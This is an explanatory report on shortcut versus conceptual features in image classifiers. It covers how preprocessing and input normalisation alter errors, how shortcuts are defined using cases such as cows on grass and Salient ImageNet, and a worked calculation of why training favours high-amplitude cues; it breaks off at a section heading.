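# Shortcuts and conceptual features in image classifiers, and how input normalisation changes their errors

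## How an image becomes a label, and how errors are counted

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as a breed of dog, a kind of vehicle or a diagnosis. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has tuned on labelled examples. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test pictures it names correctly. Accuracy does not depend on how the program arrived at the name. One classifier might label a photograph "duck" because of the bill and the body, another because of the pond. If every duck in the test pictures is on a pond, the two score the same, and the difference appears only when they are given a picture of a duck somewhere else, such as on a lawn. Which pictures a classifier gets wrong also depends on the rule by which software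 rescales the pixel values before passing them to the network.

### From file to label

A JPEG file stores a photograph, such as one of a duck on a pond, as a set of wave patterns with a strength for each. Decoding software adds the patterns together (an inverse discrete cosine transform) to recover a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Different decoders give slightly different grids because some trade exactness for speed.

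Most networks take one input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the software next shrinks the picture and cuts out the middle. To shrink it, the software computes new pixels from old ones, for example by copying the nearest old pixel or by averaging the four nearest, weighted by distance (bilinear interpolation). The crop removes whatever lay near the edge of the photograph and leaves 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3). The last step is input normalisation, which means applying any fixed rule that gives pixel values a common scale or appearance before they enter the network. Usually the software subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another.

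These steps change results. *SysNoise* (2023) measured what happens when the software used at test time differs from the software used in training. The results here are for ResNet-50, a 2015 network that is still a common reference, tested on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. With matching software, ResNet-50 classified 76.39% of the test photographs correctly. Using other decoders lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and other resizing methods lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. All the mismatches together, including some inside the network, lowered it by 3.95 points, to below the accuracy of the smaller ResNet-34. *ML-EXray* (2021) lists mistakes that engineers commonly make on phones and similar devices: using the wrong resizing function, putting the colour channels in the wrong order, using the wrong normalisation scale, and turning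 the picture on its side.

The crop also affects whether the network labels an image correctly. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, took the correctly labelled ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong in the standard central crop and tried 324 other crops of each. For 90% of them, at least one crop produced the right label. The large number of tries partly explains this figure, since for 78% of photographs with a wrong label, at least one crop produced that wrong label. Still, many of the network's counted errors depend on which part of the photograph it received.

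The numbers now pass through the network's layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple rule to each sum, for instance replacing negative values with zero. The final layer has one output per category, the class score. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the duck photograph gets scores of 2.0 for "duck", 1.0 for "hen" and 0.1 for "boat", the probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%. The program outputs the category with the highest probability.

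### What training minimises

A learned feature is a quantity that the network computes from the pixels and uses in later layers. Typically, early layers compute features that are large where there is an edge or a patch of one colour, and later layers combine these into features that are large for an eye, a wheel or rippling water. The network's weights determine these features, and the weights are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

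Training starts from random weights. For each labelled picture the computer works out a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example above the loss is 0.42, because "duck" got 66%; had "duck" got 10%, the loss would be 2.3. The computer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this a great many times. Written out for N pictures x with labels y, the quantity it lowers is

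L = (1/N) Σ_i −log p(y_i | x_i)

The formula contains pictures, labels and probabilities, but no term for how the classifier gets from a picture to a probability. A cue is any property of an image that a classifier could use to predict the label. If the bill and the pond both occur with the label "duck" in the training data, using either cue can improve this average.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate them: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link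 between position and category. It had learned to use position, though any person would have said the task was about shape. The training data could not have shown which rule was intended. This toy example establishes only that a network can learn such a shortcut.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how many different settings of the weights reach the same accuracy on held-out pictures. A training procedure that responds only to that accuracy returns one of these settings, but the objective doesn't determine which one. In practice, networks pick up some cues more easily than others.

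### Kinds of network, and the pictures they learn from

A network's design limits which cues it can use. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that picks up feathers does so anywhere in the frame. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons, as their older, fully connected network did. ResNet-50 and the more modern ConvNeXt are both convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combines information from all the patches at every layer, however far apart they are.

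Contrastive vision-language models are trained on images paired with captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text and learned from about 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. According to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), training pulls the numerical representations of a matching picture and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. A later variant, SigLIP, scores pairs with a formula that does not need the whole batch of examples at once, as *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains. To classify a photograph, the software compares it with a short text for each category and picks the closest. This works without training on the categories themselves, but the result depends on how those texts are worded. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet,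 Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, report that an open version of CLIP recognised 0% of the photographs in the category "sorrel" under that name and 98% under "common sorrel horse".

Other networks, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, learn from pictures without labels or captions. They are trained to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture.

Researchers compare most of these models on ImageNet. The version in common use, ImageNet-1k, dates from 2012 and has 1,000 categories, more than a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers report results on the validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. In 2012 a convolutional network called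 AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the contest's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The contest counted an answer as right if the true label was among the five highest scores, while the accuracies elsewhere in this section count only the top one. Top-one accuracy is still the figure most often reported in the field, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. On the original labels they measured 91.3% for EVA-02, a vision transformer, and 72.5% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images.

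A high score on ImageNet is weaker evidence of object recognition than it seems. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the star-and-moon experiment, points out that a classifier can often identify an object as well from the background or texture as from the object itself.

The labels are another problem. Crowdsourced workers saw a picture with a proposed label and only had to confirm that the object was there. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show none. An "error" on ImageNet is therefore a disagreement with a label that may itself be wrong. Guo ran 66 ImageNet-trained networks and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Of those that the relabelling could decide, 61% had a wrong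 label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no network named anything present. So if every classifier fails on a picture, it makes sense to check the label before looking for a misleading cue.

### Two kinds of test

The standard test uses images drawn in the same way as the training images, usually by splitting one collection at random. Anything that appears with ducks in the training images, such as water, also appears with them in the test images, so the test cannot distinguish a network that recognises ducks by their bodies from one that relies on the water. Telling them apart requires a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicted the label in training but stops doing so when conditions irrelevant to the category change.

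The two tests are harder to separate than textbooks suggest. ImageNet's validation images were collected up to three years after the training images, and Kisel and colleagues found odd differences between the two sets. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation images all show kayaks. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. Researchers have also built test sets with deliberate shifts, including ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other damage).

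A model that scores lower than another on ImageNet can score higher on some of these sets. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared label-trained and CLIP-trained versions of a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Both label-trained models scored 85.5% on ImageNet, while the CLIP models scored 66.3% and 67.0%. The label-trained models also did better on most of the shifted sets, perhaps because those sets reuse ImageNet's categories, but the CLIP models did better on sketches and renditions.

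### The same accuracy, different mistakes

A confusion table lists, for each true category, how often a classifier gave each answer. In the invented example below, two classifiers, A and B, each label 100 photographs of ducks, 100 of hens and 100 of boats.

| True label | A: "duck" | A: "hen" | A: "boat" | B: "duck" | B: "hen" | B: "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 18 |
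| Hen | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

A and B both get 270 of 300 right, or 90%, and have the same accuracy on ducks. But A mixes up ducks and hens, which have similar bodies, while B mixes up ducks and boats, which have similar surroundings. B may rely on water, but something else that ducks and boats share in these photographs, such as their size in the frame, could produce the same table.

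Vishniakov and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy on ImageNet photographs that people had annotated for 16 factors, such as pose, darkness and style. For each factor, they divided a model's error rate on the photographs with that factor by its overall error rate. The two label-trained models diverged on only two factors, style and objects partly hidden by a person. *ImageNet-X* (2022), which introduced the annotations, likewise found ResNet-50 and a vision transformer broadly alike. At this coarse level, models of equal accuracy often have similar weaknesses, but they differ in particular categories and pictures.

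For particular pictures there is a measure called error consistency, from *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It starts from the share of pictures on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated classifiers of the same accuracies would reach anyway:

κ = (p_observed − p_expected) / (1 − p_expected)

For A and B the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they miss the same 20 ducks, they agree on 280 of the 300 pictures and κ is 0.63. If they never miss the same picture, they agree on 240 and κ is −0.11. The confusion table above is compatible with either case, so κ is needed to tell them apart. The table is needed too, because κ is calculated only from whether each label is right or wrong, so a duck that A labels "hen" and B labels "boat" counts as agreement.

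Estimating κ precisely also takes many pictures. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated that even with 400 pictures the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, and found that many published differences between models are not statistically significant. The broader gap between people and machines was more robust. On *LAION-C* (2025), a test set with shifts designed for models trained on web-scale data, κ between models and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45.

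Suppose B labels a picture of a duck "boat". Which cue produced that answer? If the software normalised the pixels differently, would B still get the same ducks wrong, or would its errors move to other pictures while its accuracy hardly changed?

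## What makes a visual feature a shortcut or a conceptual feature

Every image classifier implements a decision rule, which assigns a label to each possible picture. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into nested classes. The widest class holds all rules, including useless ones. In their task of telling stars from moons, one useless rule is to answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, since pictures of moons contain white pixels too. A narrower class holds the rules that label the training pictures correctly. Some of these depend on accidents of individual training pictures and fail on new ones from the same source, which is called overfitting. A still narrower class holds the rules that also pass the ordinary test, including the shape, position and pixel-count rules for stars and moons. The intended rule is at the centre, and it keeps working when the pictures change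 in ways that should not matter. For example, varying the sizes of the stars and moons would defeat the pixel-count rule but not the shape rule.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails after a change that should not matter. Anyone with the pictures and labels can run the ordinary test, but somebody has to decide which changes should not matter. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

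### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The field's usual illustration of a shortcut is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A network learns from photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. It then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a beach because it learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

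Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One rule classifies the pictures using only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time for either animal on either background. The table gives their accuracy on three sets of test pictures.

| Test pictures | Cows on grass / on sand | Camels on sand / on grass | Background rule | Shape rule |
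|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 475 / 25 | 475 / 25 | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced backgrounds | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed proportions | 25 / 475 | 25 / 475 | 5% | 90% |

The background rule's accuracy is the share of animals that stand on their usual ground. If that share is above 90%, anyone who picks the more accurate rule will pick the background rule.

The most accurate rule that combines background and shape gives the same labels as the background rule. On the ordinary pictures, grass makes "cow" 19 times as likely as "camel", and a cow-like shape makes it 9 times as likely. When a cow-like shape stands on sand, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of "camel", or about 68%. The combined rule therefore follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, and shape changes only the probability it gives to each label. In real photographs, shape evidence varies in strength,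 so a very clear cow could outweigh the sand, but an unclear one would not.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a measurable version of this from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They gave 25% of the images the wrong label, so that a classifier that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A small network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Colour alone would have given 85% and 10%, so the network was mostly using colour. The same network trained on grey versions scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

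### A relation between cue, task and use

Grass is the same in all three rows of the table, and only the proportions differ. If a farmer's camera only films one green pasture and one sandy pen, with the animals always in their usual places, the background rule would work better than the shape rule, so the background is a useful cue for that farmer and not a shortcut.

Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. Suppose someone relabels the same 1,000 photographs "pasture" and "desert". The ground now defines the category, and the animal is a shortcut that predicts the label 95% of the time but fails when a cow stands on a beach. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives a real case from ImageNet, a photograph labelled "tench" that shows an angler holding up a fish. The man counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has categories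 for "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person".

Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the task and the conditions of use, not on the cue alone. Formal definitions support this, though most use the word "spurious" where this report uses "shortcut". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the label but does not predict it. These two conditions must refer to different sets of pictures, since grass predicts "cow" very well in the training photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about programs that choose an algorithm for a problem, explicitly separates the two sets and splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in use it carries no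 such information. Only the balanced row of the table satisfies this definition. When the proportions are reversed, the background still carries plenty of information, because it indicates the wrong animal 95% of the time.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no agreed formal definition. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure under distribution shift, others by the lack of a causal link to the label, and others by how easily small hostile changes to the picture disrupt it. Li and colleagues propose a comparison of two cues within one model. For cows and camels, it takes pairs of pictures that show the same animal on different ground, and pairs that show different animals on the same ground. For each kind of pair it computes

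S = P(the model gives both pictures the same label) − P(their true labels are the same)

The shortcut bias is half the difference between S for the different-animal pairs and S for the different-ground pairs. It is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the maximum, for the background rule and 0 for a perfect shape rule. The shape rule that is right 90% of the time ignores the ground, but it scores 0.18 if its errors are independent, because it gives two cows different labels 18% of the time and gives a cow and a camel the same label equally often. The measure therefore mixes ordinary mistakes with dependence on the background. Li and colleagues also prove that any classifier that is sometimes wrong and sometimes right has some shortcut feature, which suggests that the definition is too broad to capture what people usually mean by "shortcut".

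Most researchers don't use a formal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined the problem causally. The most common ground for calling a feature a shortcut was that it fails to generalise (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), harm (80) and unlikeness to human judgement (53), with some papers using several. Bell and Wang illustrate these grounds with a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but instead picked up a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. One can object that the token will mislead the network at another hospital, that it has nothing to do with lungs, that patients could come to harm, or that no doctor would use it. The same cue can count as a shortcut on one of these grounds but not on another.

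### Core and spurious features

Features can also be classified by whether they belong to the object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small input changes designed to cause errors, because the internal features of such networks are easier for people to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, they selected the five internal features that contributed most to the label. Crowdsourced workers saw the five images in which a feature was strongest, with the relevant regions highlighted, and said whether those regions were part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and by majority vote they classed 160 of the 1,160 features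 as spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 categories and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, across 357 categories.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the pictures in one of the categories, "drake" (a male duck). When Singla and Feizi added noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This is good evidence that the network depended on the surroundings in these pictures, which were the ones where the highlighted features were strongest.

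The wording of the question affected workers' answers. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without them. That answer is reasonable, because few parts of an object are strictly necessary for recognising it. The researchers switched to asking what was part of the object.

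Their definition does not depend on the conditions of use, so it can give a different result from the one based on shifts. For "space bar", the workers judged all five features spurious. But a space bar is nearly always part of a keyboard, so the keys around it would still predict the label under almost any change of lighting, camera or room. By the shift-based definition, those keys would not be a shortcut in most uses, even though they are outside the object.

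### Hard cases

Whether a texture is a conceptual feature or a shortcut depends on the task. A cheetah's spots belong in any description of the animal, and they are a conceptual feature when the task is to tell cheetahs from lions in wildlife photographs. In an online shop's catalogue, where coats and cushions have the same spots, a rule that uses only the spots is a shortcut. Bell and Wang quote a survey that lists texture, along with background and secondary objects, among "non-essential features". Geirhos and colleagues instead treat texture as one of several attributes that define an object. They consider it a mistake to treat texture as the whole definition, as when a network labels a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

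Texture is a much stronger candidate for a conceptual feature when the class is honeycomb. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, and give honeycomb and dishrags as examples of things that stay recognisable even in small patches. They used human judgement to pick ten categories dominated by shape, including clocks and hourglasses, and ten dominated by texture, including strawberries and brain coral, for their experiments. A piece of honeycomb can have any outline, so a classifier that relied on the outline would be taking a shortcut.

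Water is not part of a boat, but the two are linked because people build boats for water, not because of how somebody collected the photographs. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used software to paint the labelled objects out of ImageNet photographs and tested a ConvNeXt on the remaining scenes. Gondola and canoe were among the categories it still classified most reliably, though paddles or people left in the pictures may have contributed as well as water. A rule based on water would work on most new collections of boat photographs. It would fail in a boatyard, where the hulls stand on dry land, and for a harbour camera, which films water whether or not a boat is there.

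Colour in a skin lesion is a harder case, because the useful cue and the nuisance are in the same pixels. Dermatologists treat uneven colour as one sign of melanoma, but the colour values in the file also depend on the lamp, the camera and the patient's skin. If one clinic photographs most of its cancers under a warm lamp, a reddish tint will predict cancer in its pictures but mislead the classifier on pictures from elsewhere. Highlighting regions cannot separate the two, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals not tied to a place in the picture. Software also cannot simply remove colour differences between pictures, since some of them may come from the disease.

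People use context too. They recognise objects faster in expected settings, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when the context is missing. A driver who sees a small blurred shape on a motorway is right to use the background to guess that it is a car. Using the background is a fault only when it outweighs a clear view of the object.

### Three senses of "conceptual"

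Calling a feature "conceptual" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people have a name for the feature, such as "stripes" or "wheel", which is usually what researchers mean when they look for "concepts" inside a network. It can also mean that the feature is part of what defines the category, or that it stays predictive when irrelevant conditions change. A feature often has all three properties, as the body of a cow does, but it can have some without the others.

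| Cue | People can name it | Part of what defines the category | Stable under irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind a cow | Yes | No | No |
| Keys around a space bar | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Spots on a cheetah | Yes | Yes | Not in distant or blurred pictures |
| Camera trace in the pixels | No | No | Not when the camera changes |

Grass has an everyday name but is still a shortcut, so a name is not enough to make a feature conceptual. The traces in the last row, studied in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), have no everyday name because people cannot see them. The keys around a space bar are a stable cue, but they don't define what a space bar is. Bell and Wang give a similar example from outside image classification. The range of the tides predicts how bright the nights are because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious because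 neither causes the other, but it will remain stable as long as the moon exists.

A conceptual feature, in the strict sense, is a cue that is part of what makes something a member of the category and that therefore stays predictive when the surroundings or the imaging change. Researchers can test for conceptual features by checking whether a cue stays predictive under such changes. This test can mislead in both directions. The keys pass it although they are not part of what defines the category, and the spots, which are, can fail it when the picture is poor. Still, researchers can only argue about definitions, but they can change the background or lighting and count the errors, which makes this the most practical test available.

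### Does "intended" only mean "human"?

Geirhos and colleagues treat shape as the intended rule in their task because people tell stars from moons by shape. A critic could reply that "conceptual" then only means "what people happen to use", and that nobody has shown why a machine should use the same cues. Bell and Wang press this objection, arguing that a standard of human-likeness assumes a complete and universal account of human vision, which does not exist. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and some central findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. In medicine, developers also often want a system that does better than people, which may require it to work differently.

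Whether a cue is a shortcut is best judged against the task. The people who set the task, such as a farmer, a hospital or the makers of a benchmark, decide which changes are irrelevant, and a cue is a shortcut if it stops predicting the label under those changes. Sometimes this standard still depends on human judgement. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish labels that people assign by looking at the picture from labels that come from another source. ImageNet's labels are the first kind, so a classifier trained on them learns to reproduce a human judgement. If the picture is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the right answer doesn't depend on how anyone reads the picture. A faint pattern in the tissue that no radiologist has ever described could then be a conceptual feature, provided that it comes from the tumour and keeps predicting the biopsy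 result at other hospitals and on other machines.

This reply answers the charge that "intended" must mean "human", but it depends heavily on the owner. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which new conditions a classifier should cope with. Requiring it to cope with all conditions would make every cue a shortcut, because any cue fails under some imaginable condition. Requiring it to cope with "natural" changes is too vague, since that could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. People other than the owner also have a stake in which cues a classifier uses. In CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and classifiers trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Someone could reasonably object to this use of gender even if the proportion never changed.

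Data can help the owner identify shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest keeping photographs from different sources separate instead of mixing them. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, and training can penalise a model for relying on it. In the coloured-digit experiment, this method raised accuracy on the test set from 17.1% to 66.9% but lowered it on the training sets from 87.4% to 70.8%. The method can only find cues whose link to the label varies between the collected sources. If 95% of the cows stood on grass in every country, comparing the countries would give no reason to prefer the cow to the grass as a cue, and the owner would have to know in advance that cows can also appear on beaches.

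## Why training favours the easier cue

With the cows and camels, the background was the better predictor, but networks also come to depend on cues that predict no better than the alternative, or even worse. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a task that Harshay Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each input in one class joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and each input in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. The digit and the vehicle both matched the label every time, so either would have been enough. All the networks that Shah and colleagues trained used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle made no difference to their answers, and using larger networks or training methods meant to improve robustness did not change this.

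### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain such results by separating two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right label. If the label y is +1 or −1, and the cue z is a number whose sign points to one class or the other, then its predictivity is

ρ = P(y = sign(z))

Availability is how easily a network can extract a cue and learn from it. Hermann and colleagues use the word for anything that makes a network rely on a cue more than its predictivity would justify. That definition alone would be circular, because the only evidence of availability would be the reliance it is supposed to explain. So they directly changed two properties of the input, amplitude and nesting, and measured the effect. Amplitude is how strongly the cue changes the input, and nesting is how many layers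 of scrambling a network must undo to recover the cue.

In their main experiment, each input was a list of 100 numbers made by adding two cues together. The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut's predictivity was the same or lower, and its amplitude was the same or larger. They trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples, tested it on 900 combinations of cue values, and scored its answers from −1 (follows only the core cue) to +1 (follows only the shortcut). Even the best statistical rule can make some use of the shortcut, so they subtracted that rule's score from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, for example, the best rule weights the core cue about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut.

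When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. When the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was the weaker predictor. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. In a separate experiment with equal amplitudes, networks relied more on a cue they could read directly than on one behind several layers of scrambling.

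The network's design also affected its bias towards the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and its amplitude at 64 times that of the core cue, and found that networks with more layers had a larger bias. They also compared networks with and without a nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such a function, a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. These linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce a bias.

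### Size in the picture

In pictures, a difference much smaller than an amplitude ratio of 64 was enough to bias a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours as the cues, with the circle's colour as the shortcut. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and varied the circle from one to five times its original size of 400 pixels. When both colours had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut bias grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards its colour even if that colour was the weaker predictor. This may help to explain why networks use backgrounds so readily, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

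In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) drew three shapes, three textures and four colours, and trained ResNet-18 on classes that each combined two of these, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. They then paired features from different classes and recorded which one decided the label. The more pixels a feature covered, the more often it decided. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. Features also lost influence when their colour varied within a class, when they resembled a feature of another class, or when they were missing from some of the class's training pictures. Once size and these other factors were equal, the network showed no general preference for shape, texture or colour. However, the pictures were flat drawings on a black background, and cues in photographs are rarely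 equal in this way.

Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine photographed birds with land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for the best statistical rule. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey raised accuracy on these pictures. None of these changes affected how often the background matched the label, so predictivity cannot explain the improvement.

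### How amplitude sets the speed of learning

A small calculation shows why amplitude should matter at all. Suppose that the label y and two cues c₁ and c₂ are each +1 or −1, and that cue i enters the input multiplied by an amplitude αᵢ. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the output

f = w₁α₁c₁ + w₂α₂c₂

Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the squared loss, ½(f − y)², averaged over the examples. Each step changes wᵢ in proportion to the average of (y − f)αᵢcᵢ. At the start f is zero, so this average is αᵢ times the average of ycᵢ. The product ycᵢ is +1 when the cue is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is ρᵢ − (1 − ρᵢ) = 2ρᵢ − 1. The weight wᵢ therefore starts growing at a rate of αᵢ(2ρᵢ − 1).

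The cue's influence on the output depends on its effective weight, uᵢ = αᵢwᵢ, which begins to grow at a rate of

αᵢ²(2ρᵢ − 1)

How fast the model learns a cue depends on the square of the cue's amplitude, because a larger input produces a larger change in the weight and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger input. If the core cue has a predictivity of 0.9 and an amplitude of 1, its rate is 1² × 0.8 = 0.8. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.8 and an amplitude of 2, its rate is 2² × 0.6 = 2.4, so the model learns the weaker predictor three times as fast. Repeating a cue has a similar effect. A cue copied into four inputs instead of one starts four times as fast, which is one way to understand the experiments on size. Input normalisation can change which cue the model learns faster by changing their relative amplitude.

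The table shows the two effective weights during training, assuming the cues' errors are independent. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. When the cues disagree, the classifier predicts the label indicated by the cue with the larger weight.

| Time | Core cue | Shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 80% |
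| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 90% |
| No further change | 0.67 | 0.28 | 90% |

The shortcut also slows the growth of the core cue's weight. Weights grow in response to the remaining error, and the shortcut has already removed part of it. At time 0.5 the core cue's weight grows at a rate of 0.33, but with the same weight and no shortcut the rate would be 0.55. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues called this kind of effect gradient starvation in a 2021 theory. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the theory shows that a stronger cue reduces a network's final response to a weaker one, though it doesn't directly show the gradients shrinking during training. Hermann and colleagues add that the theory's measure of a cue's strength mixes predictivity with availability.

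In the linear model, however, the effect is temporary. The final effective weights solve u₁ + 0.48u₂ = 0.8 and 0.48u₁ + u₂ = 0.6, where 0.48 is the average product of the two cues. Neither equation contains the cues' amplitudes, so the model ends up relying mostly on the better predictor whatever those amplitudes are.

The preference for the shortcut lasts only if another factor maintains it. Training may stop early, in this example before a time of about 1.2. This is more likely when one cue is very large, because training is then stable only with very small steps, and the model needs many more of them to learn the core cue. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also maintain the preference. A cue with twice the amplitude needs only half the weight for the same effect, so the penalty on it is smaller. Adding a strong penalty of ½(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss gives final effective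 weights of 0.31 for the core cue and 0.36 for the shortcut, so the model permanently follows the shortcut.

The remaining possibility is nonlinearity. The small bias that Hermann and colleagues found in linear networks fits the calculation, provided that they trained the networks long enough to approach the final weights. They also proved, for a simplified theory of very wide two-layer networks, that amplitude produces no bias in a linear network but does in a ReLU network. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplitude and μ, where μ is the cue's average distance from zero measured in units of its spread. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.8 to a μ of 0.84, so by this formula the less predictive cue dominates once its amplitude is about 1.5 times that of the other. The proof approximates the network's behaviour and assumes that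 examples of each class are tightly clustered. It also gives little information about the size of the bias, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity.

### The neural tangent kernel

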